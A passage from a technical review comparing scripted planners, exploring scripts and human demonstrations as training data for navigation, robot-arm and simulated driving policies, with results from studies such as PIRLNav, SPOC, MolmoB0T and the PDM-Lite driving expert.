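*Habitat-Web* (Ramrakhya et al.) trained the same network on 35,000 human demonstrations and on 114,000 shortest-path ones, which made the number of recorded steps roughly equal (8.4 million and 7.6 million). In new houses, the network succeeded 31.6% of the time after training on human data and 4.4% after training on shortest paths. The team also watched 300 test runs per method and classified the behaviour. Agents trained on human data peeked into rooms in 19.6% of runs and searched exhaustively in 55.3%, close to the rates for people (13.8% and 52.1%). For agents trained on shortest paths, the rates were 3.0% and 10.1%. On a second task, which required finding an object and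 carrying it to a named place, the success rates in new houses were 8.3% with human data and 0.2% with shortest paths.

The demonstrators in this comparison were human and also lacked the planner's map, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) added a scripted expert that has to search. This frontier-exploration script builds a map as it moves and heads for the boundary between explored and unexplored space. Once its object detector finds the target, it takes the shortest route there on that map. The experiments used scans of real buildings, six object categories and about 12 million recorded steps from each source of demonstrations.

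| Source of demonstrations | Number | Success in new houses | SPL | SPL ÷ success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 240,000 | 6.4% | 5.0% | 78% |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | 44.9% | 21.5% | 48% |
| People | 77,000 | 64.1% | 27.1% | 42% |

Two thirds of the gap between the planner and people disappeared when the script had to search for the goal itself. Human demonstrations still led by 19 points, and more scripted data did not reduce that lead. Success levelled off after about 70,000 frontier demonstrations, although the team tried up to 150,000. The *PIRLNav* team suspects that the script is limited because it explores the same way whatever it is looking for. A person looking for a microwave tries the kitchen first. However, the human demonstrations took about 2,378 hours to collect.

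The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the average efficiency of successful runs. The planner's clone rarely finds the object, but when it does, it goes almost straight there. This is partly a selection effect, because a clone that can't search succeeds mainly when the object is close by. Still, the clone seems to have learned to move as directly as the planner without having the information the planner used to choose its path.

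The team then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. To give the three networks an equal start, they chose saved versions that each succeeded about 48% of the time in a sample of training runs. After reinforcement learning, success in new houses was 66.1% for the network that began with human data, 51.3% for frontier exploration and 43.6% for shortest paths. The shortest-path network did well in its training houses, but much of that success did not carry over to new ones.

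The planner's clone reached at most 48% in training houses, far above its 6.4% in new ones. It had probably memorised the training houses, which gave it a rough substitute for the planner's map.

### An agent that copied shortest paths and still explored

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reported a result that seems to contradict this account. Their agent cloned only shortest-path planners, yet it looked into rooms, explored and retraced its steps in houses it had never seen. A version trained only on object search learned from about 100,000 planner runs in 10,000 computer-generated houses. It succeeded in 57.0% of runs with 15 object categories, against 36.5% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning with a carefully designed reward. A version trained on four tasks succeeded in half of its object searches in a real six-room apartment.

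The team also trained a copy on demonstrations from an expert that explores until the object comes into view. That copy did worse, at 46.5%, and the team concluded that demonstrations of exploration did not help.

Ehsani and colleagues were surprised by the backtracking. They conjecture that the agent learns separate skills, such as leaving a room or approaching an object, and switches between them as needed. The way they generated the data makes this plausible. Each planner run begins at a random place, so many recordings start in a room without the target and show the robot leaving it. A network that generalises from these openings could walk out of an empty kitchen even though no recording shows the robot walking into one. This is consistent with the theory of policy averaging, which describes what cloning learns only for histories that occur in the data.

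The exploring expert in this comparison went from room to room and approached unseen objects until it had seen at least 75% of the objects in each room. Ehsani and colleagues state in their supplement that it used substantially more privileged information than the frontier exploration in *PIRLNav*. A learner can't know when it has seen 75% of a room's objects, so a clone of this expert also has an imitation gap. The clone's poor result is therefore weak evidence about exploration by an expert that sees only what the learner sees.

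### Why the results differ

*HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison of scripts in scans of real buildings, with 280 training categories. Two of the four training methods used DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the correct action.

| Training method | Shortest paths | Frontier exploration |
|---|---|---|
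| Behavioural cloning | 5.1% | 11.1% |
| DAgger | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| DAgger, then reinforcement learning | 37.7% | 41.3% |

In new houses with familiar categories, frontier exploration led to higher success rates with three of the methods, by 6.0, 4.7 and 3.6 points (the paper's text gives the range as 4.6 to 6.0). The exception was cloning followed by reinforcement learning, which Yokoyama and colleagues attribute to the weakness of both cloned starting points. They say their findings directly contradict those of *SPOC*.

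DAgger helps separate the two parts of the problem in the mug example. When the learner enters an empty kitchen, the planner labels the way out, so the data now include recoveries from wrong turns. With DAgger, success with shortest paths rose from 5.1% to 13.4%. But the labels still depend on a map that the learner can't see, and the frontier script still did better.

Ehsani and colleagues attribute their success mainly to varied houses, large amounts of data, strong image encoders and a transformer, a type of network that can refer back to many earlier camera frames. Their experiments show that each matters. With the number of runs held at 100,000, training in 100 houses instead of 10,000 reduced success from 57.0% to 43.5%. Cutting the number of runs to 1,000 reduced it to 19.0%. The four-task version scored 55.0% on object search. Its score fell to 19.6% with an older image encoder and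 to 44.7% with a recurrent network in place of the transformer decoder.

Yet Yokoyama and colleagues had most of these elements. They used 7.25 million planner runs, a transformer that covered the last 100 steps, and an image encoder from the same family as *SPOC*'s. Cloning shortest paths still gave them only 5.1%, so data scale, encoder and architecture are unlikely to explain the disagreement on their own. House diversity doesn't seem sufficient either, because they trained in 145 houses and *SPOC* reached 43.5% with only 100.

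House layout is the strongest remaining candidate. Yokoyama and colleagues point out that the generated houses have smaller floor plans and fewer obstacles than scans of real buildings. Houses in *SPOC* average 4.5 rooms, and its object-search agent visited about half of the rooms in a typical test house. With so few rooms, an agent that picks doors nearly at random will often find the object. In a larger house, wrong turns add up, as in the example with three choices.

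This elimination isn't conclusive. The two studies also differed in the number of categories, and *SPOC* processed its images in more detail. Cloning the frontier script gave Yokoyama and colleagues only 11.1%, so something besides the map also limited cloning in their setup. Training the *SPOC* agent in scanned buildings, with a frontier script as the alternative expert, would be a much better test.

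### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons mostly favour demonstrations that include searching. *Hydra-Nav* (2026) reports that training on shortest paths alone lowered success by 25.4% on one benchmark of scanned buildings and by 10.5% on the unfamiliar categories of HM3D-OVON, compared with training that included exploration. The model trained on shortest paths had the higher SPL, which the paper attributes to its direct routes to nearby targets. In *Learning Goal-Oriented Vision-and-Language Navigation with Self-Improving Demonstrations at Scale* (2025), an agent learned more from its own exploration than from shortest paths, while random trajectories did no better than shortest paths.

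Practice has moved unevenly in the same direction. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) argues that straight-to-goal routes don't reflect realistic search, and uses a script that chooses branches at random and backs out of dead ends. *GG-Nav* (2026) uses frontier exploration but discards runs with redundant exploration. *FloVerse* (2026) still records shortest paths but pairs each with a floor plan, which supplies part of what the planner knew. According to *Beyond Isolation* (2026), most navigation benchmarks still use shortest paths computed from a map.

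Two recent systems give reason to reconsider whether human demonstrations are better than a good exploring script. For *IntentNav*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reused 23,767 of the *Habitat-Web* demonstrations. They inferred which unexplored area each person was heading for, and trained a model to choose among such areas instead of predicting single movements. The model succeeded in 82.2% of runs on HM3D-v2, a benchmark of scanned buildings. A version that predicted single movements from camera images succeeded in 35.4%, and choosing areas at random succeeded in 58.7%. Whether a model chooses areas or single movements can therefore matter more than whether its demonstrations come from people or the frontier script, which made a 19-point difference in *PIRLNav*.

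Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *StopWatch*, used no human demonstrations. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language model on frontier-exploration runs drawn from a collection of 3.1 million. Their full system scored 83.0% on a six-category task in the same family of scanned buildings. The two systems differ too much to credit either source of data, but the large advantage that human demonstrations showed in 2023 is no longer obvious.

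*StopWatch* also shows that a clone of an exploring script can reach the object and still fail, usually because it doesn't stop. When looking for unfamiliar categories, a clone that worked from camera images alone came within 25 cm of the object in 76% of runs but succeeded in only 52%. Liu and colleagues then gave the policy a line of text at each step, taken from the simulator's labels, listing the objects in view and the distance to the target. Success on the same runs rose to 89%. On a corrected version of the benchmark, the policy with this text came within 4.5 points of the script it was trained to imitate.

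Nearly all of the script's failures came from running out of time or places to explore, so it evidently had little trouble recognising the target. The clone learned to explore, which the script also did without a finished map. The clone failed mainly at recognising and locating the object, where the script still had information the clone lacked.

In realistic buildings, the evidence now favours scripts that explore over scripts that follow the shortest path. *SPOC* remains good evidence that shortest paths can be enough in small, varied, computer-generated houses. We don't yet know whether people still make better demonstrators than a well-designed exploring script.

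### The wrong objective or too much information

Shortest-path demonstrations may have failed because path length was the wrong thing to minimise, and the learner inherited that objective. If so, this would be a clear case of a hand-written reward causing harm through demonstrations. Another possibility is that the objective was acceptable, and the demonstrations failed because the expert could see the whole map.

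A robot minimising its average path length to the mug would still have to search if it had no map, and it would try the most likely rooms first. The planner goes straight to the mug because it minimises path length using the map.

A maze experiment in *IGDrivSim* (2024) varied only how much of the maze the expert and the learner could see. The task was always to reach the goal in the fewest steps. When both saw the whole maze, or both saw only part of it, cloning quickly produced the best possible policy. When the expert saw the whole maze and the learner saw only part, cloning never taught the learner to explore.

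The results of Yokoyama and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained one agent by reinforcement learning on a reward that, at each step, equals the reduction in distance to the nearest matching object minus 0.01, plus 2.5 for success. The distance terms have the potential-based form described by Ng, Harada and Russell, so the fastest success is still the best outcome, which is essentially the planner's objective. The agent succeeded in 39.2% of runs without a map, compared with 5.1% for the clone of the planner. It also trained for twice as many steps and learned from its own mistakes, so the comparison isn't clean. But the result shows that a learner can pursue short paths and still become a fairly good searcher.

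For shortest-path experts, most of the harm seems to come from the planner's access to the map. The written objective has a smaller influence, which shows in how directly the clones travel when they succeed. It can also affect the scoring, because SPL treats the planner's route as ideal. A team that selected models by SPL might have preferred the shortest-path version of *Hydra-Nav*, which found fewer objects. Liu and colleagues leave SPL out of their main results because they consider the shortest path an unfair reference for a task that requires search.

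The objective may matter more in the gap between human and frontier-exploration demonstrations, because the exploration script is designed to cover the house, while a person looks for a particular object. But a difference in information could also explain this gap, since the script in *PIRLNav* built an explicit map and the learner had neither that map nor a depth camera.

Inferring a reward from human searches raises the same issue in reverse. If the inference program assumes that the person knew where the mug was, her looking into an empty bathroom seems to show that she likes bathrooms. The program has to model what she could see as well as what she wanted.

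Closing the gap can also require the designer to make new choices. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) keeps the all-seeing expert and adds a prior over how much the reward penalizes exploring, which guides the agent where the demonstrations cannot. The designer therefore has to specify beliefs about part of the reward. The exploration script in *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* has no explicit exploration penalty, but its designer still decides how the robot searches, because the script picks a branch at random at each junction, whatever the target is.

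## Robot manipulation and simulated bodies: scripted or trained experts against human operators

In the navigation experiments, most of the harm came from a planner that was given the object's location. A robot arm at a table has less searching to do, because its cameras usually show every object it has to handle. Scripts for arms still use exact positions that the learner never receives, but how the arm moves and grips matters much more in the comparison with human operators.

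### One model, two sources of demonstrations

The most closely matched comparison comes from Kingetsu and colleagues, who tested their automated teacher on 29 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm moves household objects such as bowls and boxes. The learner was π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. For each group of tasks, they fine-tuned one copy on 50 successful scripted demonstrations per task and another on 50 teleoperated ones. Both copies had the same training budget, and the starting arrangements came from the same distribution.

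| Task group | Teacher, single attempts | Trained on scripted demonstrations | Trained on human demonstrations | Scripted, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 79.9% | 55.3% | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| Object identity | 98.0% | 69.8% | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Varied goals | 43.0% | 45.1% | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Average | 73.6% | 56.7% | 97.7% | 96.0% |

The teacher's failures don't explain the 41-point gap, because the learner trained only on successful demonstrations. On the object tasks, the teacher hardly ever failed, yet the policy that copied it failed almost a third of the time.

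The script also had a suitable objective, which was to get the right object into the right place. That is close to what the success checker measures, and the human demonstrations achieved it too. The cause is more likely to be how the script reached the objective, or what the learner couldn't see.

### What the controller left in the data

The teacher plans a list of waypoints, such as a point above the bowl, and a proportional controller drives the gripper from one to the next. The controller commands a movement proportional to the remaining distance, up to a fixed limit. The gripper therefore travels at or near the limit until it gets close to a waypoint, whereas human operators seldom command such large movements.

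Kingetsu and colleagues measured the difference on the spatial tasks. They then capped the teacher's speed and rotation at levels taken from the human demonstrations, a two-line change to its configuration, and regenerated the whole dataset.

| Median per demonstration | Scripted | Scripted at human speeds | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a near-maximal command | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
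| Prediction error of the original π0.5 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Length in steps | 124 | 153 | 123 |
| Success of the trained policy | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

Near-maximal commands distinguish the original scripted demonstrations from the human ones almost perfectly. The difference is largest in vertical movement, where the script's commands were near the limit in about half of all frames and people's in about a tenth. Average speed differs much less. Scripted demonstrations of the same task varied about as much as human ones, so a lack of variety doesn't seem to be the problem.

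The prediction error in the table comes from π0.5 before any fine-tuning. Flow matching, the model's training method, mixes a recorded action sequence A with random noise ε to produce (1 − u)A + uε, where u is between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict ε − A. A large squared error suggests that the recorded actions are unlike those the model has learned to produce, but it does not directly estimate their probability under the model.

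Capping the speed removed the near-maximal commands and brought the prediction error slightly below the human level, but success rose by only 4.9 points out of a 42.5-point gap. Eight of the ten tasks improved, but the three training runs on the original scripted data had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so this gain is uncertain. The abrupt commands were the most visible difference between the script and people, but they seem to account for little of the gap.

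Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the path and the choice of grasp may explain more. On the object tasks, the shortfall was concentrated in three box-shaped objects poorly suited to the teacher's default grasp from above. The designer's choice of grasp thus affected the learner even though it was not part of the script's objective. Successful runs by the policy trained on scripts were also less direct, covering 3.7 times the straight-line distance between their start and end points, compared with 2.5 times for human demonstrations. In the navigation studies, by contrast, shortest-path planners left learners with a habit of taking direct paths.

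### Reinforcement learning raised success and kept the signature

The team then refined the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the binary success reward. Average success rose from 56.7% to 96.0%. The same training left the success rate of the policy trained on human demonstrations almost unchanged, at 97.4%. This system did bring back a hand-written reward, but explicitly, in the second stage of training, where it closed nearly all of the gap to human demonstrations.

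The controller's style of movement persisted. In successful runs on the spatial tasks, near-maximal commands made up 12.6% of all commands before reinforcement learning and 13.3% after it, compared with 2.7% for humans. The paths became somewhat more direct, at 3.2 times the straight-line distance, but the distribution of vertical movements moved further from the human one on all ten tasks.

A run that puts the bowl on the plate earns a reward of 1 whether the arm moves smoothly or in bursts, so training doesn't discourage a habit unless it prevents success. Moving in bursts may be harmless with a bowl, but if the tea robot learned to lift a full cup at the controller's limit, it could spill tea on every delivery and still pass a check that tests only whether a cup is on the side table.

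### What the altered tasks show about robustness

Kingetsu and colleagues also used LIBERO-PRO, which alters the original tasks either by moving the objects or by changing the goal and the instruction, for example from opening the middle drawer to opening the bottom one. They scored 57 altered tasks after excluding a few, including a drawer task they judged ill-posed. The policy trained on human demonstrations of the original tasks succeeded in about 30% of trials and never succeeded on 27 of the tasks.

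After fine-tuning on scripted demonstrations, the policy succeeded at least once on all 27 previously failing tasks. Reinforcement learning then raised its average success rate to 97.8% on the tasks with moved objects and 97.1% on those with changed goals.

These figures do not show that scripted demonstrations make a learner more robust. The teacher generated 50 demonstrations on each altered task, while the comparison policy was trained on none. The pipeline also started from that policy, so it included human training too. A test of robustness would train one policy on scripted demonstrations of the original tasks and another on human demonstrations of them, then try both policies on the altered tasks.

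The experiment does show that a script can quickly supply data for tasks that no person has demonstrated. Reinforcement learning alone, starting from the same policy and with the same amount of practice, worked on only 10 of the 27 tasks. A policy that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from, and the scripted demonstrations enabled it to start succeeding. But on one group of ten tasks with changed goals, fine-tuning on the demonstrations lowered success on five, in one case from 92% to 20%, before reinforcement learning largely restored it.

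The script had to change to cover the new tasks. With the initial settings for each group, the teacher failed all 25 attempts on 12 of the 57 tasks. It solved these only after the language model revised the settings. The pipeline therefore replaced new human demonstrations with new design decisions, most of which a program made.

The policy trained on human demonstrations scored zero on 15 of the 29 tasks with moved objects, even though the instruction and the goal had not changed. It had probably tied its movements to familiar positions, a shortcut that the human demonstrations had not prevented.

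Results from a physical arm also need careful interpretation. The team trained the scripted policy in a simulated copy of the robot's workspace, recorded its actions there and replayed them on the real arm, which succeeded in all 20 trials of each of four tasks. A policy trained on human demonstrations of one of these tasks succeeded in half its trials on that task and in none on the other three. However, the human-trained policy had to respond to live camera images, while the replayed actions did not depend on the real cameras. The scripted policy failed in preliminary trials with live images.

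### Trained experts and the choice of learning method

An earlier and much larger study suggests that the source of demonstrations also affects which learning method works best. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated walking, running and hand tasks, varying over 50 design choices. They studied adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Its output, D, estimates the probability that an action in a given situation came from the expert. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from D.

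There are several ways to compute that reward. With demonstrations from trained experts, ln D − ln(1 − D) did best. With human demonstrations, −ln(1 − D) did best. To see how these differ, let E and π be how often the expert and the learner take a given action in a given situation. An ideal discriminator gives D = E/(E + π), so the rewards become

ln D − ln(1 − D) = ln(E/π)

−ln(1 − D) = ln(1 + E/π)

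When the expert takes an action 100 times as often as the learner, both rewards are about 4.6. When the learner takes it 100 times as often as the expert, the upper formula gives about −4.6 and the lower one gives about 0.01. If the expert never takes it, the upper formula gives negative infinity and the lower one gives zero.

Orsini and colleagues suspect that this limit helps with human recordings because a learner can't match them exactly. The operators decided when they had finished, so their recordings varied in length, while every episode by the learner lasted 200 steps. People also pause to think, so they may either wait or move in the same situation. In line with this explanation, the discriminator for human data did better when it compared only situations, not actions. It also needed stronger safeguards against memorising the demonstrations.

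The formula itself can favor longer episodes, because −ln(1 − D) is never negative and a longer episode therefore never earns less. Some of the tasks end early if the simulated robot falls or drops a pen, so this reward encourages the learner to keep going whether or not it resembles the expert. The formula had a large advantage on such tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the team corrected for episode length, so much of the apparent success at imitation came from the designer's choice of formula.

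This study includes human demonstrations for only the two robotic-hand tasks, and its scores came from the reward that the trained experts, but not the operators, had learned to maximise. It is therefore weak evidence about which source of demonstrations is better to learn from. It is still good evidence that a method tuned on trained experts may do worse on human demonstrations.

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), known as robomimic, directly compares machine-generated and human demonstrations. Behavioural cloning from machine-generated data succeeded 65.3% of the time at lifting a cube and 64.7% at moving a can. With demonstrations from one experienced operator, it succeeded 100% and 95.3% of the time.

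The mixed quality of the machine-generated data confounds this comparison. Mandlekar and colleagues recorded a reinforcement learning agent at regular points during its training, including when it was still poor at the task. Skill also mattered among the human operators. With 100 demonstrations of the can task, cloning reached 83.3% using data from two experienced operators and 56.7% using data from two inexperienced ones. The human advantage in the main comparison may therefore be largely due to comparing experts with a mixture of skill levels.

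As in the study by Orsini and colleagues, the best method depended on the source of the demonstrations. BCQ, an algorithm that learns from recorded runs and their success rewards, reached 91.3% on the cube with machine-generated data, well above cloning. On human demonstrations of a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a rod, it reached 50.0%, compared with 78.7% for cloning. The nut task had no machine-generated data, because a trained expert requires a reward that can train it, and the reinforcement learning agent could not solve the task even after substantial tuning.

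Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Human Demonstrations*, trained a small expert for each LIBERO task, starting from a few human demonstrations and continuing with reinforcement learning on a reward for completing the task. Vision-language-action models trained on recordings from these experts had an average success rate of 81.9%, compared with 76.6% for models trained on human demonstrations. On the longest tasks, the models trained on human demonstrations did slightly better, at 66.0% to 63.0%.

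Models that learned from more conventional trained experts, whose movements were jittery, scored only 69.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the 12.6-point difference to smoother and more consistent motion. This fits the main finding from the scripted teacher, since two experts with the same goal can teach a learner very different things. The human-trained model here scored far below the 97.7% reported by Kingetsu and colleagues, so the size of the expert's lead may depend on the training setup.

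Neither human demonstrations nor those from trained experts helped much with new tasks. Models trained on one set of 90 tasks succeeded on unfamiliar ones 1.5% of the time with human data and 2.1% with the trained experts' data. Combining the two raised the success rate to 5.2%, which is still very low.

### Scripts as the only source of robot data

*MolmoB0T* (2026), a project from the research institute Ai2, is the strongest evidence that scripted demonstrations can be enough. Its planners produced 1.7 million demonstrations in simulation, about 5,700 hours of robot experience, and the team trained its policies on these without real-robot recordings. The team started from a network pretrained on images, video and text, which gave the policies some information about the human world but none about how people steer robot arms.

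In 120 pick-and-place trials with a real arm in four rooms, the main policy succeeded 79.2% of the time, and a version of π0.5 trained largely on real demonstrations succeeded 39.2% of the time. These models differ in design, so the team also trained the architecture of the older π0 on the scripted data. That version succeeded in 46.7% of trials, while π0 itself, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 9.2%.

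Part of the advantage came from camera placement. The simulator placed cameras almost anywhere around the workspace, whereas DROID, the large collection of teleoperated demonstrations used to fine-tune π0 and π0.5, mostly has views from near the robot's shoulder. In the one room with that familiar view, π0.5 reached 63.3% and the main scripted policy 70.0%, a difference of two trials in 30. The π0 architecture trained on scripts still beat π0 there, 53.3% to 20.0%. Wide variation in the scripted data therefore probably explains much of the result, and a designer can add such variation to a simulator far more easily than to a team of operators.

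Unlike simpler planners, the scripts in *MolmoB0T* restart their sequence up to three times if the object slips or the gripper misses it. During training, the team sampled these retries three times as often as ordinary frames. The planners also add small random errors to their movements, proportional to the size of each movement, so the recordings show the arm correcting itself. The exploration scripts in the navigation studies similarly let the learner see an expert recover from an unproductive start.

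It is unknown how much the retries contribute. In the team's experiments on the data, more demonstrations helped in both simulated and real tests, more object types helped mainly in simulation, and more environments made little difference.

What counts as a good demonstration still depends on written rules. For example, placing an object in a bowl is successful if the bowl supports at least half of the object's weight and has not moved more than 10 centimetres or turned more than 45 degrees. A planner can therefore push the bowl 9 centimetres across the table and still succeed. This is fine for most purposes, but the designer decided how much disturbance a person would accept.

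### Making a planner move more like a person

If the problem with a script is how it moves, changing the motion should help, and in one recent experiment it helped a great deal. In *DATAFARM*, Sahoo, Huang and Silver (2026) used a real arm and a version of π0.5 trained on DROID's teleoperated demonstrations. They chose three tabletop tasks that their planner could solve but the pretrained model almost never could. Fine-tuning the model on 20 successful planner demonstrations per task hardly helped. They then changed how the planner moved and collected 20 new demonstrations per task.

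The alterations make the planner's motion resemble the recordings in DROID in three respects:

- *Posture.* An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in the same place with its elbow in many positions. The planner considers up to 12 solutions and picks the posture most common in human demonstrations.
- *Path.* A network summarises each movement as a list of 16 numbers, z. The planner adds the penalty (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) to its usual costs for collisions and abrupt motion. Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of z in the human data, so the penalty grows as the movement becomes less typical.
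- *Timing.* The planner keeps the path and adjusts the speed along it with the same penalty. An added term pulls the arm towards the slow speed at which operators open and close the gripper.

Each policy had 20 trials on each task.

| Fine-tuning data | Successes in 60 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Unaltered planner | 5 |
| Altered planner, without the timing step | 0 |
| Altered planner, without the path step | 9 |
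| Altered planner, without the posture step | 14 |
| Altered planner, all three steps | 34 |
| Human demonstrations of the same tasks | 37 |

With all three alterations, success rose from 8.3% (5 of 60 trials) to 56.7% (34 of 60), close to the 61.7% reached with human demonstrations. Sixty trials are too few to show that the last two rates are equal, and the policies trained on human demonstrations completed more of the intermediate steps on every task. The rise is much too large to be chance in the trials, but each figure comes from only one trained policy per task.

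The model also lost more of its earlier ability when fine-tuned on unaltered planner data. Before fine-tuning, it could fold a cloth, which the planner could not do, in 90% of trials. After fine-tuning on the other tasks, it succeeded in 77% of trials with unaltered planner data, 85% with altered planner data and 95% with human data. The differences are small for 60 trials each, but they are consistent with unfamiliar motion pushing the model further from its earlier training.

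Like the original, the altered planner follows a written objective. The new terms measure distance from human motion, and Sahoo and colleagues chose their weights. The target values came from human examples, so the designer no longer had to write down what a natural movement looks like.

*TANDEM*, which divides long tasks between a planner and a teleoperator, uses the same alterations for the planned parts. On five tasks that the pretrained model never completed, 20 mixed demonstrations per task raised average success to 60%. When the task was to put bread on a plate and cover it with a cloth, the operator controlled only the covering. With 524 seconds of operator time, the mixed method produced 40 demonstrations and full teleoperation produced 14. The resulting policies succeeded 75% and 30% of the time, respectively.

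The two methods performed about equally well with a similar number of demonstrations. A policy trained on 20 mixed demonstrations succeeded in 45% of trials, and one trained on 21 fully human ones succeeded in 50%, a difference of one trial in 20. The benefit came from having more demonstrations, and the planned segments did not make each one noticeably worse.

A similar repair works on programs written by a language model. In *Agentic-Teacher* (Teng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent studies runs in which π0 failed and writes a program that completes the task from just before the mistake. The system then reruns the program with small random errors added to the arm's movements, removes frames in which nothing happens, and discards demonstrations on which the original π0 has an unusually high prediction error. The last step selects successful demonstrations that fit the model's existing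 behavior. Training on the result raised success on ten long LIBERO tasks from 79.4% to 87.8%, compared with 81.4% after training only on the model's own successful runs.

Teng and colleagues changed both where the demonstrations start and how they look, so the improvement can't be credited to the filtering alone. Starting from the learner's own mistakes resembles DAgger, which also helped in the navigation experiments.

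### Intent or familiarity

Human demonstrations may work well because they reflect what people want, or because models such as π0.5 have already learned from many hours of teleoperation, in which people steer robot arms. In the second case, fine-tuning on more teleoperation requires a small change, while a model fine-tuned on a planner's output has to learn both a new way of moving and a new task.

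Success rates favour familiarity, partly because they barely measure intent. An operator's unstated preferences could raise the score only indirectly, for instance if a careful approach also made the grasp more reliable.

The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Their reference demonstrations did not have to include the target tasks, so the alterations could not have encoded what anyone wanted done with these toys and bowls. The alterations supplied typical postures, paths and speeds, which was enough to close most of the gap. They may also have carried some general preferences. Operators slow down before closing the gripper, perhaps because they don't want to knock things over, and the altered planner does the same. But if the tea robot used such a planner, it would carry the cup at a human pace and could still pass close to the person's head.

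The speed-capping experiment by Kingetsu and colleagues is the main difficulty for this explanation. π0.5's average prediction error was as low on their slowed demonstrations as on human ones, yet success with them was still 38 points lower. Familiarity measured this way is clearly not sufficient, and neither is familiarity by the measure Sahoo and colleagues used. When they left out the path step, 89% of the planner's movements still fell within the main range of the human data in a two-dimensional summary, but the policy succeeded in only 15% of trials.

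These results can all hold if success depends on details that don't show up in an average. Capping the speed left the teacher's route and its grasp from above unchanged, and a few frames around the grasp can decide whether a run succeeds. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that some motions are easier to learn. Yang and colleagues got their best results from experts that moved more smoothly and consistently than people do. But those experts had started from human demonstrations, so they may also have kept some of the way people move.

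*MolmoB0T* fine-tuned π0.5 on the scripted data, which raised its average success rate in simulation from 10.0% to 36.0%. A model with the π0 architecture and no earlier robot training reached 41.5% after training on the scripted data. π0.5's extensive earlier training on human teleoperation gave it no visible advantage in learning from scripts, but the comparison is loose because π0.5 trained on these data for 15,000 steps and the other model for 200,000.

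On this evidence, familiarity and ease of learning probably explain more of the measured human advantage than intent does. A better way to separate these explanations than any of the experiments above would be to pretrain one copy of a model on teleoperation and another on scripts, then fine-tune each copy separately on both kinds of demonstration for the same new tasks. If familiarity matters, the copy pretrained on scripts should learn better from scripts. If human demonstrations still worked better for both copies, they would have to contain something useful that the model's earlier training doesn't explain.

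## Experiments that change the script and keep the learner fixed

Replacing a planner with a person simultaneously changes the information behind the demonstrations, the way the robot moves, the variety of the recordings and the aim. Editing the planner allows a narrower test. Researchers change one rule, have the program record the same tasks again and train an identical network on the new recordings. Any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs then comes from that rule. Kingetsu's team did this by capping the speed of their robot-arm teacher.

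The most detailed work of this kind is on simulated driving, where one rule-based driver has supplied the training data for several leading systems.

### How PDM-Lite drives

CARLA is a simulator in which a car follows set routes through towns while other vehicles cut in, pedestrians step out and roadworks block lanes. The learner drives using cameras and often LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances. The demonstrations it learns from often come from PDM-Lite, a program that reads the exact position, size and speed of every road user from the simulator.

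*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the program works. It first searches the map for a route and turns it into a dense line of points, which it shifts sideways where the car has to leave the lane. It predicts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming they keep doing what they are doing. It then computes a target speed from the gap to whatever is ahead and simulates its own car at that speed. If the car's outline would overlap another vehicle's, the program sets the target speed to zero. A controller turns the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake.

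The target speed comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research. In its standard form, the car's acceleration is

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its preferred speed on an empty road, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and Δv is the speed at which that gap is closing. The designer chooses the smallest acceptable gap s₀, the following time T, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b. Choosing these constants means specifying by hand some of the trade-offs that Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could specify.

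### Braking later for a visible pedestrian

By default, PDM-Lite slows down when it predicts that a pedestrian will enter its path, even if a parked car still hides that person from the learner's camera. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the constants in the speed formula so that the expert brakes later and more sharply and stops about 4 metres from the pedestrian, who is easier to see by then. Networks trained on the new recordings had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, while the expert's own rate did not change.

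Early braking, which a passenger might well prefer, had no visible cause in the learner's images, so the network had to infer from the look of the street whether somebody might step out. With late braking, the images showed a pedestrian directly in front of the car when the expert braked. Zimmerlin and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the improvement, and the result supports their explanation because the edit changed little else.

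One of the remaining cases was a night-time test in which the headlights revealed a pedestrian only a couple of frames before the collision. PDM-Lite would have braked before the pedestrian appeared in the camera image, so its recordings gave the learner no examples of braking in that position.

### Limiting the expert to what the learner can see

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, edited PDM-Lite much more thoroughly. Some of their changes remove information from the expert. The edited expert ignores road users outside the learner's camera view, and whether a road user counts as visible also depends on its size, the weather and the time of day. The expert reacts only to traffic lights that the camera can show. Because the learner does not receive the speed limit and sees signs only occasionally, the expert drives no faster than the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed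 of nearby traffic.

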